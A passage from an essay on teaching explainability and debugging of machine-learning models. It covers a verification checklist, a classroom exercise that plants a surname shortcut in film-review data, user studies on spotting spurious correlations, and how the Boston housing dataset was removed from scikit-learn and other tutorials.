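| 2. Compute one tiny case by hand | 30 minutes | The library gives a different answer, or the parts don't add up |
| 3. Run the tutorial with pinned versions | 15 minutes | An import fails, or the numbers differ from the printed ones |
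| 4. Vary one default | 30 minutes | The conclusion changes with the setting |
| 5. Test on a model whose right answer is known | 2 hours | The tool misses the answer, or finds the same "fault" in a sound model |
| 6. Repeat in a second implementation | 1 hour | The results differ and the student can't find out why |
| 7. Write down when not to use the method | 15 minutes | The list would fit any method |

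The times are estimates for a model that trains in a few minutes, and they add up to almost five hours. A lecturer with only one lab session should keep the question, the known-answer test and the list of limits, and train the models beforehand.

### The evidence for each step

A useful question has an answer that could turn out to be wrong, such as "Does this loan model rely on postcode?" It helps to name a suspicion first, because Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations of faulty image classifiers could reveal a visible fault if the user already knew what to look for, but not reliably otherwise. Moosvi and colleagues also have students gather the relevant facts about the data and the model's intended use, apply common rules of thumb and justify their choice, instead of simply accepting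 the library's defaults.

A hand calculation can catch errors that look like rounding. XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP)* works through a house price model with three features. The model predicts 24.2 for one house and 22.5 when it knows no features, so the three Shapley values must add up to 1.7. The page gives 2.5, 1.23 and −2.13, and arrives at a prediction of 24.1. A reader could easily ignore the missing 0.1, especially as the page warns that the sum may be inexact in practice. But the third value is a slip:

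−1.1/3 + 0.9/6 − 0.5/6 − 5.3/3 = −2.07

With −2.07, the unrounded values add up to exactly 1.7. The example shows that checking by hand can find a mistake, but not that students who check by hand learn more.

Pinning means installing the exact package versions that the tutorial's writer used. It would have kept the PyTorch lesson on Captum running, but it doesn't make every number reproducible. Many scikit-learn models involve chance, and their `random_state` argument defaults to `None`, which gives a new result each time. In an example from scikit-learn's *common pitfalls*, fitting one classifier twice to the same data gives a first coefficient of 8.85 in one fit and 6.71 in the next. The student should therefore set the random seed as well as pin the versions.

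Varying a default is a small version of the audit described earlier. Spinning Up, OpenAI's free course on deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by trial and error), has a good example to follow. One task in its *Exercises* compares two values, 0 and 80, for a setting that controls how much the program trains to predict future rewards. The student runs each value with three random seeds, at about ten minutes a run, and can see whether the setting affects the results more than chance does. Moosvi and colleagues recommend the same kind of side-by-side comparison for building intuition.

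The robustness benchmark showed how far two versions of one attack can differ, which is the main reason to try a second implementation. Comparing code also helps people find their own mistakes. *challenges of spinning up* (2023) describes a learner's own PPO program that misbehaved, especially on Atari games. The learner looked for the cause by checking the program against OpenAI's Baselines code and a blog post on 37 implementation details. Agreement between two libraries is weaker evidence than a difference between them, because they may share a default.

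The support for the written limits comes mostly from teachers' experience. One instructor in the paper by Moosvi and colleagues has students reproduce a published result that depends on a data error, then correct the error and see the model lose some or all of its apparent value. Students reportedly become more sceptical of results that look too good. Nobody seems to have tested the seven steps together, and Moosvi and colleagues present their strategies as advice that still needs validation.

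### A lesson with a planted shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but has no real connection with it. If a lecturer plants one, the class knows what a correct explanation should highlight, as Bastings, Ebert and colleagues showed in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). The lesson below adapts their method to Captum's integrated gradients tutorial on film reviews.

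The lecturer starts with 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, and adds 2,000 more. For each addition, the lecturer copies a review at random and tosses a coin to choose which invented critic's surname to put at the start. If it lands heads, the lecturer adds "Oswick" and labels the copy negative. If it lands tails, the lecturer adds "Ferrant" and labels it positive, in both cases regardless of the review's sentiment. The names must not appear in the original reviews, but they must be in the model's vocabulary, or the model will treat them as the same unknown word.

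Students then train two small networks of the same design: model A on all 12,000 reviews and model B on the original 10,000. They test both on 1,000 new reviews with surnames and coin-toss labels. Model A should be right almost every time, while model B should be right about half the time because the text contains no information about the coin toss. Bastings and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 99.95% for LSTMs, a type of small text network, trained with shortcuts and 50% for those trained without them. On ordinary short film reviews, the shortcuts lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points from 87.8%, so a normal test would not have revealed them.

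Before running Captum, students predict the explanation from a toy model:

score = 2 × good − 2 × dull − 6 × Oswick + 6 × Ferrant

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a score above zero means a positive review. The baseline contains none of the four words.

| Review contains | Attribution of "good" | Attribution of "Oswick" | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 0 | 2 | Positive |
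| good, Oswick | 2 | −6 | −4 | Negative |

The surname should therefore have the largest attribution in signed reviews, while explanations of unsigned reviews should show no trace of the shortcut. Students need to understand this before they do any safety work, because someone with only unsigned reviews could inspect hundreds of explanations without finding the shortcut.

The class now explains model A's predictions for 200 signed reviews and counts how often the surname ranks first among the words supporting the prediction. If it ranks first in 170 reviews, the score is 85%. The other 30 are failures of the explanation, because the accuracy test already showed that model A follows the surname.

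Bastings and colleagues tried eight versions of integrated gradients, which differed in the baseline, the number of steps, and whether they explained a probability or a raw score. Across all the methods they tested, some popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while one that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Changing only the baseline and recounting the 200 reviews would cover the step on defaults.

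### Checking that the model really uses the cue

A highlighted surname doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without a shortcut, a small text tag in the picture. They compared each integrated gradients map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and they treat anything above 0.75 as high.

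| Images | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog photographs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the model that ignored it as for the model that used it. A student who saw only one map could hardly have told which model it came from.

A better test is to change the input. Students take 400 unsigned reviews that model A calls positive, add "Oswick" to each, and count how many the model now calls negative. If 380 change, the score is 0.95. If only 12 change under model B, its score is 0.03. Adebayo and colleagues use the same measure, and treat a model as relying on a shortcut if it scores above 0.85 and as normal if it scores below 0.1. The test takes a few lines of code, but the student must already suspect the surname. An explanation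 can suggest the surname as a suspect, and the test can then confirm it or rule it out.

Students should also work out what the highlights can't show. In a harder version of the exercise, every added review contains both surnames, and the label depends on which comes first. A map can highlight both names but can't show that their order matters. Other shortcuts are hard to see at all. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of images in one class, they had trouble detecting the shortcut with the attribution and concept methods, even though they knew it was there.

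### Scoring the students

The assessment needs a new shortcut, such as an invented film studio, because the class already knows about the surnames. The lecturer gives half the students a model with the shortcut and the other half a sound model, without telling them which they have. Each student can earn four points:

- predicting, before running the tool, what it should show if the model is faulty and if it is sound
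- reaching the right verdict on the model, and naming the cue if there is one
- proposing a test that changes the input
- describing a fault that the explanation would miss

The sound model is essential. Suppose 17 of 20 students reject the faulty model and 7 of the other 20 reject the sound one. The 85% rejection rate for the faulty model then overstates the students' success, because many of them are suspicious of any model in a test.

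Published results suggest that students can spot a flawed classifier under favourable conditions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at its predictions for ten pictures, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. But the ten pictures included two revealing mistakes, and nobody saw a sound classifier. The students also saw each picture twice, so some of the improvement could have come from the second look.

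Less helpful conditions produced weaker results. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier on pictures with every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The classifier scored 97% on backgrounds with no animal in them. Fifty-four people then rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend models for sale. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the sound model and one with a planted background. With each of two other methods, it fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for the faulty one, but some people still recommended the faulty model. Most people noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, so seeing the problem didn't always lead them to reject the model.

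Only some of the 200 participants in the 2022 study were warned about possible shortcuts. Unwarned participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each of three explanation methods and 4 with no explanation, which suggests unease but not rejection. Among warned participants, only the group using the concept method TCAV clearly rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. A lecturer should ask students both what the model relies on and whether they would deploy it, because the answers may not match.

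Researchers disagree about how much explanations can help with unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes that some methods may be effective. Even so, a student may miss the necessary information in an explanation. In experiments reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), including a wolf and husky task with 242 people, uninformative highlights even made participants worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation.

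### Documentation written to teach ideas

Some maintainers already write pages that can serve as part of a lesson. According to OpenAI's *Introduction* to Spinning Up, the company built the course because people often asked how to start contributing to AI safety. It kept the code for each algorithm short, separate and close to the pseudocode, and left out some tricks that improve performance. This makes the code easier to learn from but, according to the page, less suitable for scientific comparisons.

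The best exercise for a safety course has students study a silent bug. They run a training program with and without the bug, using three seeds for each version, and compare performance. They then explain the bug without looking at the correct code. For a bonus, they identify which settings would have hidden it. A lecturer could write a similar exercise for TRL by putting a bug in a reward function.

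Spinning Up is dated, however. OpenAI released it in November 2018, supported it intensively for three weeks, and added PyTorch versions in January 2020. OpenAI now fixes only serious bugs and plans no major updates, so students will need other material to learn preference training for language models.

The user guide for Fairlearn, a library for measuring and reducing unfair differences between groups, begins with a chapter on fairness in machine learning, then covers assessment, and then mitigation. A reader who works through it in order learns why a fairness score can be incomplete before learning how to calculate one. Someone who goes straight from a search engine to a function's reference page misses that introduction.

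The scikit-learn chapter on common pitfalls uses pairs of examples labelled "Wrong" and "Right". In one pair, the wrong version rescales the training data but not the test data, and the error is 62.80 instead of 0.90. Another pair uses 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 columns and random labels, so no model can predict the labels better than chance. The wrong version picks the 25 most promising columns using all the rows, including those later used for testing, and reports an accuracy of 76%. The right version picks the columns using only the training rows and gets 50%.

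That second pair is a complete known-answer test in about twenty lines. It is also persuasive, because a student who makes this mistake would normally see only a pleasingly high score. The chapter's weakness is that it comes twelfth of fifteen in the user guide, so a beginner could train many models before reaching it.

### How the Boston housing data left the tutorials

For years, scikit-learn's examples included the Boston housing dataset, which the maintainers now strongly discourage people from using. It describes 506 areas with 13 features and a median house price. Harrison and Rubinfeld published it in 1978 to study how much people would pay for cleaner air. Tutorial writers used it to teach regression, and later to demonstrate explanation tools, because it was small and came with the library.

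One column, B, is 1000(Bk − 0.63)², where Bk is the proportion of Black residents. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* explains that Harrison and Rubinfeld assumed house prices would first fall and then rise as this proportion grew, but gave no basis for the turning point of 63%. The formula also loses information, since a value of 136.9 could mean that 26% of residents were Black or that all of them were. A student who drew a SHAP chart for this model could report that "B" raised a price without knowing what B measured.

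In July 2017 a user asked scikit-learn's developers to replace the Boston housing data with house prices from Ames, Iowa. Varoquaux (2017) refused in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*: "No the Boston data will not go". Varoquaux argued that breaking people's lecture notes does real harm, and that removing data about society hides inequality without fixing it. Nunez-Iglesias (2017) replied in the same thread that tutorials teach general principles, so another dataset would do, and that none of the library's tutorials mentioned the column on Black residents. This was the stronger argument, because students can't learn about discrimination from a column that nobody discusses.

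By October 2020 volunteers had removed the Boston housing data from scikit-learn's examples and tests, and the developers had to decide what to do with the function that loaded it. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, favoured keeping the function as a lesson, with a warning when anyone called it. Adrin (2020) expected most people to ignore a warning, but thought that if the function was going to be removed, they would have to change their code, and would probably use a replacement if the message included one they could copy.

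The scikit-learn maintainers decided to remove the Boston housing dataset. The version 1.0 page *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* says that the function will be removed in version 1.2, explains the ethical problem and gives code for loading the California and Ames data instead. SHAP later deprecated its own copy in favour of the California data, which its introductory notebook and Captum's house price tutorial now use.

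In smaller libraries, some corrections began with a report from one reader. *Naive Bias[tm] and Fairness Tooling* (2021) describes how a reader found the Boston data in the main tutorial for FACET, a tool that Boston Consulting Group advertised as helping people make "more ethical decisions". The maintainers replaced it within a day of the report. The reader also found the data in the documentation for CausalNex, a causal modelling library from a McKinsey company, and the CausalNex maintainers began replacing it too.

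The Shapley exercise from XAI Tutorials still uses a simplified version of the data. In *Assistance with replicating the code from data science*, a learner asks for help because code from an online course no longer runs. The error message at least gives the reason for the removal. Pinning a version from before 1.0 would have made the code work, but the learner would not have seen that explanation, so a teacher who pins versions should also read the later release notes.

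Fairlearn's maintainers kept the data as a teaching case, and their loading function prints a warning by default. But the sample code on their page turns off all Python warnings before calling the function, so a student who copies the code won't see the warning.

### What maintainers can do

The most useful thing maintainers could add to a tutorial is a note beside each default that can change a conclusion, giving the value's source and when it last changed. TRL's paper index already gives sources for many settings. One line would often be enough, and even "chosen for speed" would be more helpful than no reason.

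Tutorials could also show one failure, using scikit-learn's "Wrong" and "Right" format. SHAP's introduction could include the eight-row AND example, which shows how leaving out background data changes the scores. Captum's image tutorial could run the same attribution on an untrained network. Either example would take less space than another chart of a successful result.

When researchers disagree, a link to each side is better than a long summary. For example, SHAP's reference page could link to both Kumar and colleagues' objections and Janzing and colleagues' paper. The maintainers could still recommend a default.

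Time is the main constraint. Many open-source maintainers are unpaid, and every new example is more code to keep working. Even OpenAI, with paid staff, stopped developing Spinning Up. Maintainers also have to keep pages short for beginners. *Naive Bias[tm] and Fairness Tooling* suggests that writers choose familiar datasets partly so they don't have to explain them, an understandable way to keep attention on the tool.

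Teachers can do some of this work. When a class finds a misleading default or a broken example, it has done the hardest part of a good bug report, and the teacher can send the maintainers the few lines of code that reproduce the problem, along with a proposed correction.
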